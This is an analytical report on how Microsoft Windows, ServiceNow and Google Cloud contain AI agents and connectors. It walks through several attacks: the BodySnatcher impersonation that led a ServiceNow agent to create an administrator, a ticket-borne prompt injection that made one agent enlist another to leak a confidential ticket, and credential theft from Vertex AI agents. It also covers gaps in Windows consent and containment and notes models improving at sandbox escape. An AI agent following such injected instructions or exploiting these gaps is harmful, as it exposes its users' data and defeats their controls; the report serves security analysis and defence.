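Microsoft has built something close to IsolateGPT's hub into Windows. In the design Microsoft announced at its annual conference (*Ignite 2025*, 2025), the operating system keeps a list of connectors, relays agents' calls to them, and runs them where they can't reach the user's files without permission. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, has to ask for the user's consent, and so do outside agents such as Manus and Anthropic's Claude. Who built an agent therefore matters less on Windows than how a developer packages a connector and what the user agrees to.

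Most of this design was still a preview when Microsoft released a newer containment system, Microsoft Execution Containers, in October 2026.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks a third-party agent on her PC to find last week's travel receipts. The agent needs a connector that can search files. Origin's *ODR* (2026), a reverse-engineering study of preview versions of Windows, shows most of what happens next:

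1. The agent looks for connectors in the on-device registry, which is Windows' list of them. It picks the one for File Explorer.
2. The registry entry gives the command that starts the connector. Windows has rewritten this command so that it starts a proxy instead, and the agent never talks to the connector directly.
3. The proxy identifies the calling program from its process, digital certificate and package details. It refuses a few programs outright, including Command Prompt and PowerShell.
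4. The proxy applies the administrator's access rules, such as a ban on remote connectors, and checks that the connector has supplied a valid list of its tools.
5. Windows looks up whether this user has allowed this program to use this connector. If she hasn't decided yet, Windows asks her. A separate prompt covers access to her files.
6. Windows runs the connector under a separate agent account, in its own session, and the proxy passes messages back and forth.
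7. Windows logs the calling program, the connector and the outcome.

These checks are architectural enforcement. The user's answers are in a database that only the operating system's account can open, so a hostile line in a receipt can't add a permission.

But the proxy identifies the calling program rather than the individual agent. When Origin's researchers started the proxy from a debugger, Windows asked whether to let the debugger use the connector. Windows would presumably treat a program that runs several agents as one caller. Once the user has chosen "always allow", Windows lets that program call that connector without asking again, even if the call came from an injected instruction.

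The larger gap is that developers don't have to register their connectors, and the checks are mandatory only for connectors in the registry. Origin points out that an unregistered connector can still run on Windows, and an agent can start it directly without the call going through the proxy.

### The agent workspace

For tasks that require an agent to click and type in ordinary programs, Windows has the agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop where the agent can work while the user does something else. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that each agent gets its own account there, much as a second person would on a shared PC. In early versions, people who tried to shut down while Copilot was working could get a warning that someone else was still using the PC.

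The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the machine. The agent's account can then use programs installed for all users and open folders that all users share. It can also request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the feature was enough to make these folders available. A later build let the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

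Copilot's own feature for operating programs used the same kind of account. Microsoft's design principles also forbid giving any agent more authority than the user who started it. That user's authority is the U in the permission formula for a chain of agents.

The separate account lets the user keep working and lets an administrator distinguish her actions from the agent's. Microsoft also considers it more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks. The drawback is that an agent can't automatically use whatever the user has open on her screen.

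### Built-in and outside connectors

Windows came with 11 built-in connectors when Origin examined it in March 2026. They covered files, settings, opening programs, arranging windows, troubleshooting and the screen magnifier, among other things. Microsoft runs them under the agent account, as it does packaged connectors from outside developers. The proxy, the consent prompts and the log also apply to both.

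Outside developers must do more before their connectors qualify. According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*, they must give the connector a package identity, usually by putting it in MSIX, a Windows app format. An app with an older installer can keep that installer and get an identity through an additional package. A production release needs a certificate from an authority that Microsoft's root programme trusts. The connector must also be an ordinary executable program, and its package must declare which of the user's folders the connector requests access to.

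Microsoft can revoke the certificate if the connector turns out to be malicious. However, the connector's name in the consent prompt comes from a file the developer wrote, so a dishonest developer could choose a reassuring name.

The developer also has to list the connector's tools in advance, and the list must match what the connector reports when it runs. Otherwise, a connector could show harmless tools when the user installs it and change their descriptions later. An agent's model reads those descriptions and may follow instructions hidden in them. The list doesn't cover what the tools return, so a web search tool can still return a hostile page.

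In May 2025, Microsoft's Windows Experience Blog listed security testing of a connector's interfaces among the planned requirements for the registry. The criteria Microsoft published that November covered packaging, declared privileges and containment, but not testing.

Built-in connectors meet the packaging rules because they are part of Windows, so in practice only outside developers have to do extra work to comply. Microsoft's connectors may also have a functional advantage. A contained connector has no direct access to the user's settings, yet the System Settings connector can switch a PC to dark mode, presumably through a route into Windows that outside connectors don't have. Third-party agents can also call this connector, so any advantage is over rival connectors, not rival agents.

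In return for the extra work, a developer gets a connector that any compatible agent can find, without building a separate integration for each agent. Users can see and manage connectors in one place.

Remote connectors are harder to control because they run on someone else's server, where the agent account on the PC can't limit what happens to the data. A developer or administrator can add a remote connector to the registry with Microsoft's command-line tool, and the proxy then checks and logs calls to it. Origin found that Windows allows remote connectors unless an administrator disables them.

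### One approval for every connector

In the preview, when a connector requests permission to read the user's files, the permission is granted to the host application, the program the user is talking to, and not to the connector. Microsoft's documentation on containment says that once the user agrees, every connector the host uses in that session can also read the files.

Suppose the employee's expenses agent uses one connector to find receipts and another to look up exchange rates. The receipt connector asks for access to her Documents folder, and she agrees. The exchange-rate connector can now read the contracts and payslips in that folder too, although it never asked for access and doesn't need it.

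Let Rᵢ be the files that connector i requests, and suppose the user approves every request. With separate permissions, connector i could read only Rᵢ. With shared permissions, each of n connectors can read

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

where ∪ means "everything in any of these sets". Adding an agent to a chain under the permission formula can only reduce what the chain may do. Adding a connector to a host has the opposite effect, because one more request can widen the access of all the others.

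This matters more because a contained connector can use the internet, as the exchange-rate connector needs to. If its developer is dishonest or an attacker has taken it over, it can read the payslips and upload them without breaking any limit that Windows enforces. Microsoft's cloud sandboxes for untrusted agent code are stricter and block outgoing connections by default (InfoQ, 2026).

One advantage of this choice is that a user with eight connectors answers one question about her files instead of eight. If Windows also asked about each of the six folders separately, she could face 48 questions. She would probably approve them all without reading them, so the finer system would protect her no better. Developers also benefit because connectors can work together on a file. For example, one can find a spreadsheet and another can edit it without a second prompt.

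The preview falls well short of Microsoft's own principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". A developer can declare a need for Documents alone, but the per-agent setting covers all six folders together, and "always allow" has no obvious end date. In Origin's test version, the consent database also had only one category of file access, which covered the known folders as a group.

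Windows already records which program may call which connector, so it could also record which folders each connector may access. It could then give a connector access, without a prompt, to any folders it declares that the user has already approved for the host, and refuse access to the rest. This would keep the exchange-rate connector from reading the payslips, but it would rely on developers to declare only the folders their connectors need.

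### Connectors that Windows can't contain

Many developers distribute connectors as MCP bundles, a package format whose specification Anthropic hosts. *Ignite 2025* offered bundles as an alternative to MSIX, but according to Microsoft's bundle documentation, they can't run in the agent session. They also don't appear in the registry by default. The same limits apply to other connectors without a package identity.

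A user can get around this by turning on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Packaged connectors still stay contained, but an unpackaged connector can then run through the registry in the user's own session, where it may be able to reach their files, settings and stored passwords.

The setting lets developers try out an existing connector before they repackage it, and Microsoft presents it as a tool for testing. It also gives users access to connectors whose makers may never support MSIX. But it makes containment depend on the format the developer chooses. Microsoft even instructs developers to leave a connector unpackaged if they want it to run in the user's session. An honest developer might do so to save time, but a malicious one would do so to escape containment and would then only have to persuade users to change a setting, which is quite easy to do through installation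 instructions.

The switch also applies to every unpackaged connector on the PC, so someone who turns it on for one useful connector lowers the protection against all the others. Companies have some defence because administrators can set a minimum security level for connectors on each device, but home users have to rely on the warning.

### Containers for the agent's own code

The registry controls connectors, but an agent can also write and run a program. Without further restrictions, that program has all the rights of the user's account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June to restrict such programs. A developer lists the files and network addresses the agent's code may reach, and the operating system enforces the list.

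MXC offers several kinds of container:

- A process container restricts a single program and starts quickly, so it suits coding agents.
- A session container has its own account, desktop and clipboard, and suits agents that work for a long time or operate other programs.
- A Linux container runs Linux development tools on Windows.
- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine that uses the processor's hardware for stronger separation.

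Microsoft is developing the last of these partly because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes MXC as the next step after the agent workspace. Session containers serve much the same purpose.

A developer can't easily predict every file that an agent will need to list, so MXC has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks anything outside the list. Learning mode also blocks it but records the attempt, so the developer can see what the agent was missing. Permissive mode allows the action and records it. This reduces the problem of too many prompts better than a shared approval does, because the developer does the detailed work once and the user doesn't have to. But if the developer leaves an agent in permissive mode, MXC logs the agent's actions without containing it.

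A list of allowed network addresses also helps with the uploading problem. A developer could put the exchange-rate connector in a container that can reach only one website and none of the user's folders. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives a similar example, in which an agent called Sai can run commands only in an approved folder and Windows blocks it from writing anywhere else.

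The agent can't change its own list, but its developer can change it or choose not to use MXC at all. Clubic reported in October 2026 that Microsoft planned to let administrators set their own restrictions on process containers through Intune, its device management service, regardless of what the developer had allowed. Until that is available, MXC protects customers much better when a careful developer's agent is misled than when the developer is careless.

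First-party and third-party agents use the same containers. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex both support MXC. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Nvidia's OpenShell also supports it and that Anthropic plans to.

### Identity and publisher in Microsoft 365

An account on one PC is of little use to an agent that works across a company's mail, files and cloud services. Companies that use Microsoft 365 manage their employees' accounts in a service called Entra. Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity there, with its own cryptographic credentials.

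Windows 365 for Agents lends agents PCs that run in Microsoft's cloud. *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how an agent takes a machine from a shared pool, does its task and returns it. Microsoft ties the agent's identity to the session and not to the machine, which makes sense because another agent may use the same machine next. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the compromised machine is a disposable cloud PC, but anything the agent could reach from it is still at risk.

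The agent's separate identity makes the logs much more useful. Microsoft keeps the user's prompt and the agent's actions in Agent 365, its management service for agents. Entra records sign-ins by both the human and the agent. If payroll files leak, an investigator can find out who assigned the task and which agent opened the files.

An administrator can also attach limits to an Entra Agent ID, but the ID doesn't set any by itself. For example, giving an ID to an agent that can read every mailbox doesn't restrict which mailboxes it can read.

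Microsoft 365's agent catalogue groups agents by publisher: Microsoft, its partners, or the customer's own organisation. These groups match the first-party, partner-built and customer-built agents in the office suite example. They are labels that show administrators whom to call when an agent misbehaves. They don't stop an agent from opening a file, so they aren't trust tiers on their own.

A publisher category becomes part of an enforced tier when an access rule refers to it. For example, an administrator might block partner-built agents for everyone outside the finance department, and the service would then refuse to run them for those users. If the administrator only consults the category when deciding which agents to approve, the protection depends on her judgement. The mail or file service enforces permissions attached to an agent's identity in either case, because it checks them on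 each request.

Microsoft announced in November 2026 that Agent 365 held more than 50 million agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). Labels are attractive partly because no large customer can examine each of its agents closely, and sorting them by publisher is quick. But a customer's own agent, built in an afternoon, may deserve less trust than a partner's agent that passed a review, even though the label "our own organisation" sounds safer.

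### Release status in late 2026

Microsoft announced these features over about 18 months and often described them in the present tense well before customers could use them.

| Feature | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-device registry and proxy | Public preview since November 2025; Microsoft's overview still had a prerelease notice in May 2026 |
| File Explorer and System Settings connectors | Public preview since November 2025 |
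| Agent workspace | Limited preview; MXC session containers now do a similar job |
| MXC process, session and Linux containers | Generally available since 7 October 2026 |
| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available by June 2026 |
| Entra Agent ID | In use in Windows 365 for Agents; support on ordinary PCs announced, with no clear release |
| Intune restrictions on MXC | Not part of the October release |
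| Agent 365 | In use |

Microsoft may still release the registry, but a developer who packages a connector for it today takes a risk. An earlier platform page, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, put the registry and the agent workspace at the centre of Microsoft's plans. By late November 2026, *Build and run agents locally on Windows* presented MXC instead and mentioned neither.

Reports conflict on Entra support for ordinary PCs. In July, Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) described Agent 365 as already using Entra and Intune to enforce MXC limits on particular agents. Exame reported in October that Microsoft had left these controls for later. Nex Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* listed Entra identity and Agent 365 rules among the features Windows had gained by November, but didn't give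 a release stage. That month, Microsoft still wrote on its own page that Entra "will help distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's. A company that needs this separation now can get it on Microsoft's cloud PCs, but shouldn't assume it works on its employees' laptops.

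## ServiceNow: outside callers admitted under employees' identities

Microsoft's separate agent accounts let a company give an agent less authority than the employee it works for. ServiceNow, whose cloud platform runs IT support and other office processes for large companies, by contrast treated outside callers as whichever employee they claimed to be. An attacker anywhere on the internet could claim to be an administrator. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) in 2025 and named it BodySnatcher.

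### How outside agents got in

The flaw began with Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Virtual Agent matches an employee's message to a workflow, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket, and can do only what the workflow's developer wrote. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so ServiceNow has to establish which program sent each message and which employee wrote it.

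The program identifies itself with a credential. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025) explains how an administrator can choose a fixed token instead of OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program access to another. Account linking then connects the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* describes an automatic version, which typically matches people by email address so they don't have to log in separately.

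ServiceNow later introduced Now Assist agents, which use language models, and added channels to the chatbot's interface so that outside agents could talk to them. The new channels kept the fixed token and the automatic linking.

### Three choices that combined

ServiceNow gave these channels the same secret on every customer's system and didn't change it. Anyone who learned the secret could contact the chatbot of any company where the channels were active. This access alone gave an attacker very little, because the chatbot still treated the caller as an unidentified outsider.

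The second choice was to accept an email address as proof of identity, with no second factor such as a code from a phone. This is reasonable if only the company's own Slack integration holds the secret, since the employee has normally already signed in to Slack. But because every customer shared the same secret, nothing confirmed that the address belonged to the caller, and most work addresses are easy to find or guess.

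These two weaknesses let an attacker impersonate any employee, but only to a chatbot. AppOmni rates the resulting risk as fairly small. The worst use Costello found was to send support staff a request that seemed to come from an administrator. The attacker wouldn't have seen the staff's answer because ServiceNow sent replies to a preset address.

The third choice was to install the Now Assist agents application with an example agent that could create records in any of the platform's tables. This too seemed tolerable, because the agent acted with the permissions of the employee using it. An administrator could already create those records by hand, and an ordinary employee gained no new rights. The agent also asked for confirmation before each change.

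ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records in tables, so an agent that can create records in any table can create an administrator. Costello showed that a caller with no account could impersonate an administrator, have the agent create a new user with the administrator role, and then log in as that user.

Impersonation became much more serious because the agent could be given a goal instead of following a fixed workflow. Costello described the result he wanted, and the agent worked out the actions and kept track of details that he couldn't see over a one-way channel. Its requests for confirmation went to the preset address, but he could approve the changes without reading them by replying in the same impersonated conversation. The confirmation step was meant to check that the user agreed, but the platform took Costello's approval as the user's.

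This differs slightly from the confused deputy problem. The agent correctly used its caller's authority, but ServiceNow had misidentified the caller. In the permission formula for a chain of agents, U was the administrator's permissions, and the outside caller had no grant or ceiling of its own to reduce them. If ServiceNow had put outside callers in a tier that could never create users or assign roles, an attacker impersonating an administrator could still have done damage, but couldn't have created another administrator this way. A legitimate outside agent that sets up accounts for new staff would then need a narrow exception.

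### A login on only one entrance

ServiceNow had also built an official way for outside agents to connect. It used Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange tasks, and required the caller to have a ServiceNow account. Costello did not need to bypass this login, and he found no way to do so.

The A2A interface, the official route to the agents, required callers to log in, then rewrote their requests in the chatbot's format and put them in the chatbot's queue. The chatbot's own, older interface accepted the same kind of request directly, without that login. It relied on the shared secret and an email address.

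Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking every access suggests putting the decisive check at the component that starts an agent, where the routes meet. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow did check there that the agent was active and that the user had the necessary permissions. But by then the platform had already accepted the false identity. A better check would also have covered how the user had proved her identity, and would have blocked an "administrator" who had supplied only an email address from having accounts created.

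Any active agent could run through the older route, even if no one had deployed it to a channel with Now Assist enabled. AppOmni writes that people generally believed an agent needed such a deployment to run outside of testing. An administrator who had never deployed the example agent would reasonably have thought it was out of reach.

Some companies probably had this entry point before they had a use for it. A reply in ServiceNow Community's *Does ServiceNow Support A2A yet?* (2025), posted two days before Costello reported the flaw, gave December 2025 as the general release date for the external-agent features.

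### Disclosure and repair

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed it on most of the systems it hosts. It replaced the shared credentials, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install updates.

The public learned of the flaw on 12 January 2026. The Stack describes a quiet fix, an advisory that only customers could read and a late CVE number. ServiceNow had reserved the number on 28 October, according to the official record it wrote and MITRE (2026) hosts, so only its publication was late. ServiceNow told Costello that it waited so that customers who run the software on their own machines could update.

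A later flaw suggests this was a sensible reason. Help Net Security's *ServiceNow pre-auth RCE exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-6875)* (2026) reports that ServiceNow disclosed a different critical flaw on 13 July 2026, around the time these customers got their updates. Attackers were trying to exploit it within a week.

ServiceNow rated BodySnatcher's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the flaw's official record that January.

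However, an attack would have been hard to spot. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether someone has impersonated the user. An investigator would need other clues, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address. A separate agent identity would have been a clearer clue.

AppOmni sells security software for ServiceNow and promotes it in the same post, so its stronger claims need checking. It calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date but offers no comparison to support this. According to ServiceNow's record, an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The record doesn't mention AI agents taking over a system, but it still confirms the main point, because an administrator is entitled to create other administrators.

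According to AppOmni's own post, the full attack applied only to customers who had installed the Now Assist agents application, which included the example agent. Costello also told TechInformed, less precisely, that all customers were at risk because they all had that agent.

### Which of AppOmni's remedies the system enforces

AppOmni warns that customers could recreate the same weakness in channels and agents they build. It recommends that they strengthen account linking, require approval for new agents and retire unused ones.

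Stronger linking is the most architectural of these, and AppOmni is right that it would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. ServiceNow already had ways to do it. For example, its instructions for text-message chats describe how to link accounts with a PIN and an authenticator app. But an administrator can't just select the stricter option in a menu, because a script has to carry out the second check. If the script doesn't, the setting enforces little more than a written rule would. The employee also has to be available to confirm the link, which brings back some of the inconvenience that automatic linking removed.

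ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, its tool for managing agents, can hold an agent back until a designated "AI steward" approves it, but the protection depends on the steward's judgement. This approval step probably wouldn't have caught the example agent, because ServiceNow supplied it and customers tend to review what they build themselves. An approval that applies only at deployment would also miss agents that are active but not deployed, as the example agent was on many systems.

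The same tool marks active agents that haven't run for more than 90 days, and a person decides whether to switch them off. The platform won't run an agent that is switched off. That block is architectural, but it depends on someone regularly reviewing the marked agents. ServiceNow could have spared its customers this review for the example agent by shipping it switched off.

Customers have little control over ServiceNow's own mistakes. ServiceNow chose the shared secret, the email-only linking and the example agent, and Costello told The Stack that customers mostly have to rely on the vendor for a fix. They also can't easily judge the vendor's testing in advance. MIT's AI Agent Index found no published third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

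### Agents that enlist other agents

In November 2025, two months before BodySnatcher became public, AppOmni described another way for a person with little authority to reach a powerful ServiceNow agent, this time without a false identity. By default, Now Assist agents on the same channel belong to one team and can find one another, so an agent that can't finish a task can pass it to one that can.

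Costello tested this with a user who could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. The user wrote a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, but it enlisted a more powerful agent, which copied a confidential ticket's contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

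The more powerful agent was the same example agent he used in BodySnatcher. Removing it made both attacks harder, but customers can build similar agents.

These agents normally act with the authority of whoever started the conversation, in this case an administrator. If ServiceNow had applied the full permission formula, the categorising agent's narrow grant would have ruled out any changes to the ticket, and the attack would have failed. But the formula would also have disabled most of what makes the feature useful.

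ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, it left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a paid product to protect against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the finding, but ServiceNow didn't dispute how its agents behave.

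AppOmni advises customers to require confirmation before powerful tools run. That works better here than it did against BodySnatcher, because the prompt goes to a real administrator, who may notice that a request to categorise a ticket has become a request to copy one. Costello told AdExchanger that human approval was the only real fix, but conceded that it undercuts the automation.

His post also recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams, which is less demanding. An agent that reads strangers' tickets then can't call one that changes records, even if no one is monitoring them. Agents within a team can still misuse one another's tools, and a task that crosses teams has to be handled another way.

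### Later changes to the entrances

ServiceNow's newer design for outside agents corrects some of the choices behind BodySnatcher. ServiceNow (2025) describes access over A2A with OAuth or API keys. In the setup instructions on its community site, each customer generates its own secret, so a leak at one company no longer exposes the others. In another article on that site, Shinde describes a switch on each agent that allows third parties to call it. Outsiders could then call an example agent only if someone had turned on its switch.

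The switch is useful only if it applies to every interface that outside callers can use. ServiceNow's connecting software, AI Agent Fabric, supports both A2A and the company's own "External Agent" protocol, and the older chatbot interface serves Slack and Teams. Closing old interfaces would be safer, but it would break integrations that customers depend on. The alternative is to send every request through the same check of the caller's identity and tier, which takes more engineering but ensures that a forgotten interface can't have looser rules.

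ServiceNow has also had problems that no agent tier could have prevented. In June, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that someone had apparently abused a faulty interface to reach customers' data. The critical flaw that ServiceNow disclosed in July let outsiders run their own code and take over a customer's whole system, including the part that enforces access rules. The updates for it added Guarded Script, which limits the kinds of code that can run in the platform's sandbox.

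That November, the security company Varonis found that users with certain limited roles could take over an administrator's session, in one case through a Now Assist button, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性*. The logs would record the attacker's actions as the administrator's. ServiceNow fixed a related flaw, but Varonis reported that users with these roles could still run code in other people's sessions.

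## Google Cloud: customer agents running under a Google-managed account

On Google Cloud, a customer's own agent could act with the authority of Google's platform, unlike at ServiceNow, where an outside caller could act as a customer's employee. Customers' agents on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's hosting service for agents, run by default under an account that Google creates and manages. In early 2026, two security companies showed that code inside such an agent could take the account's credentials and use them to read the customer's stored files. One of the companies also downloaded restricted Google software.

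### Whose authority the agent uses

Programs on Google Cloud act through service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people. Suppose the IT department in the office suite example uses Agent Engine to run its onboarding agent, which prepares accounts for new staff. When the agent opens a file, the storage service checks what the agent's service account may do. It doesn't check the permissions of the person who created the agent, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. In the permission formula for a chain of agents, this removes U, the user's permissions, and leaves only the agent's own grant.

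By default, Google decides what that grant contains. It creates an account for Agent Engine in each customer's project, gives it a standard role, and uses it for every agent there unless the customer chooses otherwise. Google calls this kind of account a "service agent", though it isn't an AI agent. Google Cloud states that these accounts can have read-only access to all the files and analytics data in the project. The onboarding agent may need only a template for welcome letters, but if the company keeps payroll files in the same project, the agent's account can read those too.

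### Three projects and one account

Google Cloud groups resources into projects, and an account normally needs explicit permission to use anything in a project. An agent on Agent Engine involves three of them:

- The customer's project holds the company's files and databases.
- The tenant project hosts the running agent. Google manages it and dedicates it to that deployment.
- The producer project belongs to Google and holds the software behind the service.

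The onboarding agent's code runs in the tenant project. Access rules should have limited what it could reach in the customer's project and kept it out of the project containing Google's internal software. But the default account had permissions in all three projects, so anyone who obtained its credentials could reach all three.

The account may have had this reach because Google's platform used it both to fetch the software images (packaged programs) needed to build an agent's environment and to run the customer's code. If so, the code would have inherited permissions that only the platform needed.

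### What Unit 42 reached

The most detailed evidence comes from Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks published in March 2026. The researchers deployed an agent containing a tool that they had written to reveal the credentials of the account it ran under. They then tried those credentials in each project:

| Project | What Unit 42 reached | What remained protected |
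|---|---|---|
| Customer's project | All data in the project's storage buckets | The storage permissions allowed reading but not changing files |
| Tenant project | Files about the agent's deployment, including its code | No limit reported |
| Google's producer project | Restricted software images, and a list of others | Google says the account can't alter production images |

Unit 42 used the credentials to read files in the tenant project's storage buckets. The credentials failed only on a restricted bucket inside Google, which was named in one deployment file. The Hacker News (2026) confuses the two by reporting that the credentials couldn't open the tenant project's buckets.

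The images contained Google's proprietary code, which an attacker could search for further flaws. Ordinary customer accounts couldn't open the repositories, so Google had evidently meant to keep them private. Altering the images would have been much worse, because an attacker might have tampered with software that other customers' agents use. Google told Unit 42 that it prevents this with controls nobody can override. The researchers also criticised the file format Agent Engine used to store the agent's code, because loading a tampered file can run an attacker's program, but they didn't test such an attack.

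### XM Cyber's findings and Google's answer

Two months earlier, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), written for the security company XM Cyber, had described the same weakness. A user who could update an existing agent but had no permission to read the customer's storage could add malicious code to one of the agent's tools. The code would run the next time anyone used that tool. It could then take the Google-managed account's credentials and read stored files, all chat sessions and the agents' memories.

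The permissions Shparaga and Hasson list also cover changing and deleting memories. An attacker might therefore be able to plant false information for an agent to use later, although they don't report doing so.

They call this a confused deputy attack, though the term fits somewhat loosely. In Hardy's example, a user tricked a compiler into misusing its permissions, whereas this attacker rewrites the deputy's code.

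Their second finding concerned Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads machine-learning work across several computers. A user with view-only access could get full control of a cluster's main computer. From there, they could obtain the credentials of another Google-managed account and read and write files, logs and databases.

According to Shparaga and Hasson, Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

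Google's answer is easier to defend for the agent than for the cluster, where a role called "Viewer" lets people change a database. Anyone who may rewrite a program can usually make it do whatever its account allows, so administrators should treat permission to update an agent as a powerful one. But Google is stricter about accounts that customers create. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, a developer who deploys an agent under such an account needs a separate permission to use the account. Shparaga and Hasson name no equivalent permission for the default account, so a company could let a developer update the onboarding agent without realising that this also let her read the payroll files.

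Google had faced a similar complaint before. *Transitive Access Abuse* (Traxler, 2024) reported that the Google-managed account behind Document AI let users read any stored file in the same project. The problem therefore isn't specific to language models, although an agent platform gives more people a way to run code under such an account.

Some limits held in these tests because Google checks both the token's scopes, which determine which Google services it can address, and the account's role, which determines what it may do there. The token can do only what both allow, so overly broad access in one is harmless only while the other stays narrow. In Unit 42's test, the scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them, but the account had no permission by default to use the company's data in those services. In the Ray cluster, the account's role included permission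 to obtain other accounts' credentials, but the token's scopes blocked it.

### What nobody has observed

Both sets of findings come from researchers' own tests, and neither team reports an attack on a real customer. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions*, nevertheless classes the matter as an "AI Incident" that led directly to harm; "hazard" would have been a better label. Tech Jacks Solutions writes that nobody has confirmed any exploitation or assigned the flaw a CVE number, the usual identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.

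The tests also don't show that a stranger could take over a well-built agent by sending it a hostile message. Unit 42 wrote its malicious agent itself, and Shparaga and Hasson assumed that the attacker already had access to the customer's project. A real attacker would first need a way in. Unit 42 worries that a company might deploy a ready-made agent, shared online by another developer, that hides malicious code behind a useful function. A stolen developer account would also work. Prompt injection might be enough against an agent whose tools can run arbitrary code, but neither team tested this.

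Both companies sell products that address such risks, so they have an interest in making the findings sound serious. However, Google's documentation supports the central claim about access to storage. In July 2025, before either report was published, Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*, a Japanese version of its page on access control, stated that the accounts' permissions included read-only access to all stored files and analytics data in the project.

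### A custom account or an identity for each agent

Google recommended to Unit 42 that customers replace the default account with one of their own. The IT department would create an account, give it only the permissions that the onboarding agent needs, and select it when deploying the agent. Someone who stole the agent's credentials could then open the letter templates but not the payroll files. They probably couldn't open Google's internal repositories either, since these rejected customers' ordinary accounts.

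A custom account can still have more permissions than an agent needs. Google's instructions begin by giving the account a predefined role, and Google Cloud warns that predefined roles often contain more permissions than necessary. Agents can also get excess permissions by sharing an account. If the department uses one account for five agents, each agent can do everything that any of the five needs to do.

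The second remedy gives each agent its own identity, much as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID does. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the agent can initially write logs, call language models and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Someone has to grant it access to the company's files separately. When the agent acts for a user, the logs include both identities.

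Google also ties the identity's tokens to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief can't use a stolen token from another machine. Customers can turn this protection off to let agents share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it. The protection probably won't stop malicious code that makes requests from inside the agent, so customers still have to limit the agent's permissions.

For customers with many agents, an administrator can set a boundary that limits which resources a group of agents can reach, regardless of their other permissions. This is close to a tier's upper limit on access, so a customer can put its own agents in different tiers. In one of Google's examples, several agents process warranty claims, and the one that coordinates the work can't see personal or financial records.

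### The default after the reports

The default account was still the same in August 2026. Google had changed the documentation and parts of the deployment process and had added a better option, but customers had to opt in to it.

Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* described identities for individual agents in November 2025, before either report came out. In April 2026, just after Unit 42's report, Google Cloud recommended these identities in its setup instructions but kept the Google-managed account as the default. The August instructions, which use the service's new name, Agent Runtime, have the same recommendation and default.

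Unit 42 says its findings led Google to document more clearly how the platform uses accounts. It also notes that Google changed how agents built with its development kit are deployed, so the code from the original test may no longer work. The change could make one method of attack harder without reducing the account's permissions.

Google may also have narrowed the account's role while keeping the account as the default. Its setup instructions don't show whether it did, since they describe the role only as containing the permissions that deployed agents require. The general warning about read access to all of a project's data remained on the access control page after Google renamed the platform. A customer who relies on the default should therefore check the role's current permissions.

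Google's pages are also inconsistent about how finished the alternative is. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* lists identities for agents on Agent Runtime as generally available, while Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still labels them a preview. A cautious company might stay with the default for that reason alone, and Google's recommendation wouldn't prevent this because it is only a written rule.

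### What a working default is worth

A broad default account saves customers work. The onboarding agent can read its templates the first time it runs, and nobody has to learn Google's permission system. With a narrow account, someone has to list the permissions the agent needs, often by watching it fail, and update the list whenever the agent gets a new task. An administrator who tires of this may grant a broad role to stop the errors.

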